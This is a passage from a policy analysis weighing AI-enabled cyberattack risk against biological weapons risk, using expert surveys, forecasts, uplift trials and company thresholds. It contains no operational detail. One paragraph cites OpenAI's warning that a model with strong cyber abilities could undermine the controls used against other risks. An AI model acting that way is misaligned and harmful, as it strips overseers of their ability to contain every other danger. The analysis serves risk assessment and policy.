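GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* applies a similar method to programs that spread by themselves between computers. It supposes that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build exploits that take over widely used software without any action by the victim. Under that assumption, cybersecurity experts and forecasters in a small survey roughly tripled their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. GovAI put the additional damage at billions of dollars a year.

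On these estimates biology leads, probably by a factor of ten or more. But worms are only one kind of cyberattack. If all cyber damage were $500 billion a year and AI raised it by 20%, the increase would be $100 billion a year, the same as Righetti's figure for biology. A 20% increase is not an extreme assumption, since experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, a difference of about 52%. Many expected AI-assisted deception to be a main cause, though, so much of the difference would come from fraud rather than break-ins.

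Neither comparison settles which risk should rank higher. Righetti's $100 billion figure depends on a gain in laboratory ability that no trial has yet shown, and the 20% increase in cyber damage is only an illustration.

Even for cyberattacks, where the data are better, estimates of risk depend partly on judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links AI test scores to the number, success and harm of attacks in nine scenarios. It also compares human experts' estimates of the increase in risk with those of language models. The experts' estimates are much higher, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

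### Quiet years and unequal evidence

Biological attacks are rare, so the lack of a known AI-assisted one is very weak evidence that the danger is small. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. The chance of three years without an attack is 99.7% under the first estimate and 97.0% under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would, after three years without an attack, still give the second a 49.3% chance of being right. It would take about 300 years without an attack to rule out a yearly chance of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

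Evidence about the yearly chance of a serious attack accumulates faster for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. If the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack were 90%, three years in a row with one would be about 90 times as likely as if the chance were 20%. This is one reason the reports' wording on cyberattacks could change within two years while their uncertainty about biological weapons remained.

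Failed biological attacks would add only a little information. Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would become an epidemic, so counting all attacks would give researchers only about five times as many events to learn from.

The ranking also depends on what researchers can test and publish. Suppose AI improves equally fast in both fields, but researchers publish ten cyber results a year and one biological result. Readers would see many more warnings about cyber, even though neither risk had grown relative to the other. The actual imbalance in published results comes partly from secrecy and partly from cost. Bengio and colleagues note that comprehensive studies of AI's effect on weapons development are rare and expensive.

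Secrecy can also make the biological risk seem larger, if readers assume that withheld results must be alarming. The number of published results is therefore a poor guide to the size of either risk. A change in results when the same test is repeated is better evidence, because it does not depend on how many other tests researchers publish.

### What surveys of experts add

Experts answering a survey can consider severity, secrecy and rare events together, whereas no single test covers all three. Their answers help rank cyberattacks and biological weapons only if the survey has separate questions about each.

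The largest recent survey groups cyberattacks and biological weapons together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. One of its 24 risks, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", covers malicious software, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another, dangerous capabilities, also includes both cyber offence and weapons development.

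The experts gave the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no additional measures (95% interval, 15.1% to 27.5%). With practical, cost-effective measures, they put the chance at 12%. Experts named this category among their three greatest concerns more often than any other risk, though only 26.8% named it.

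Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe with examples such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. An expert thinking of an engineered pandemic and one thinking of a destructive computer worm could therefore have given the same answer. The result supports concern about the category as a whole, but it cannot show which of the two risks the experts would rank first.

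The probabilities should also be read with caution. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Participants rated only subjects they knew, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The last round was in November 2025, so the answers cannot reflect Mythos Preview or the break-in at Hugging Face.

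In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI test results would change their answers. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

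Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already five times their baseline.

A later survey suggests that real test results change people's forecasts less than people predict. After o3's result was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters and specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the participants were different.

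Parry and colleagues then told the participants the results of the laboratory trial. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's results most accurately, with medians of 8% success without AI and 16% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, had predicted 30% and 40%. But these groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

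The participants expected to react more strongly to a positive trial. If a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. This difference is reasonable because better models could soon make a negative result out of date, while a positive result would probably also hold for later models. Still, the participants did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for people using AI in a repeat of the trial was 7% success in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

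Safeguards changed the estimates about as much as AI's abilities did. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if models were also protected against jailbreaks and companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. A report could therefore rank biology lower after a new screening law, even if models had improved.

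The severity threshold in the question can also change the order. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%. Participants most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked in a lower group, with transport accidents. Such use includes more than biological weapons, but the result fits the invented example, since a low threshold gives more weight to frequent events. A threshold of a million deaths would exclude most of them.

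### Which risk should lead?

Peppin and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, give the main grounds for thinking that biology has had too much weight. They argue that a claim that AI increases biological risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that account. They found the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature" or limited in their methods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a US national commission on biotechnology similarly concluded that the models of late 2024 did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond existing sources of information.

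The laboratory trial later gave this view some support. But Peppin and colleagues wrote before novices with AI outscored virologists on a written test, so their description of the evidence is partly out of date. Limited evidence of a risk also does not mean the risk is small. If the yearly chance of an attack is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the average is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one.

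Sceptics can reply that the same reasoning would justify worrying about any imaginable disaster. This is a fair objection to giving the higher figure an even chance without a reason. The disagreement is then about how much evidence a severe risk needs before it deserves precautions. Cheap precautions need less evidence than expensive ones, so even someone who accepts much of the sceptical case could support the screening of orders for genetic material.

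Others think biological weapons should stay first in the ranking because of their severity, whatever happens with cyberattacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls AI-enabled biological weapons a "qualitatively different threat class" because they can reproduce and because the costs favour the attacker. Anthropic's policy is close to this position, since it has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks.

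In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that an attack on the grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Better exploits alone would not be enough, because the attackers would also need to coordinate action against dozens or hundreds of targets. Van der Merwe thinks that AI that could enable less skilled attackers to do this would probably pose worse risks in other fields.

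But he also finds that a $10 billion attack would be much easier, and the power grid is only one target. Computer worms reproduce too, so self-replication does not clearly separate the two risks. Scientific American reports that researchers built a prototype AI-powered worm in an isolated environment and warned that water, food, energy and health care all depend on networked computers. Their warning describes how cyberattacks could become very severe, but it includes no estimate of deaths.

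Always ranking biological risk above cyber risk has another weakness. OpenAI has warned that a model with strong cyber abilities could undermine the controls OpenAI uses against every other risk. Some of the severity of a biological attack may then be due to the cyber ability that made it possible. A fixed ranking would miss this, and it could not change in response to new evidence about severe cyberattacks.

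The third position, argued by Anterola and colleagues, is that companies have set their thresholds with limited justification and often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. Two companies can then make different release decisions while claiming to meet similar commitments. For instance, the same cyber abilities could put a model past OpenAI's High level but not past Google's threshold, which depends on expected harm.

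In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* rated the model's biological weapons risk as "Limited", partly because of the developer's own uplift study. The report judged Beam's contribution "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning people could already get comparable help from models they can download. This may be true, but the method has a flaw if every developer uses it. If five successive models each add 5% to the risk, they raise it by about 28% in total, yet every developer can call its own contribution small.

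A company may want to play down a danger to avoid scrutiny, but it also has a commercial reason to publicise a model that finds thousands of software flaws, because that impresses customers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low, partly because many participants expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might worry people. The companies published them anyway. This counts against the idea that they consistently hide cyber ability, though it does not show that they publish everything.

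A company's interest in a result also does not make the result false. On cyberattacks, Mozilla, AISI and Hugging Face have each provided evidence that does not depend solely on a developer's claims. Outsiders have confirmed much less about biology, so the complaint about company interests is harder to answer there.

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way to measure models against them, so that outsiders could audit companies' claims. They think this is feasible for cyber at about the level of OpenAI's High rating, although their numbers are illustrative. For biology, they identified the missing evidence but could not set a threshold.
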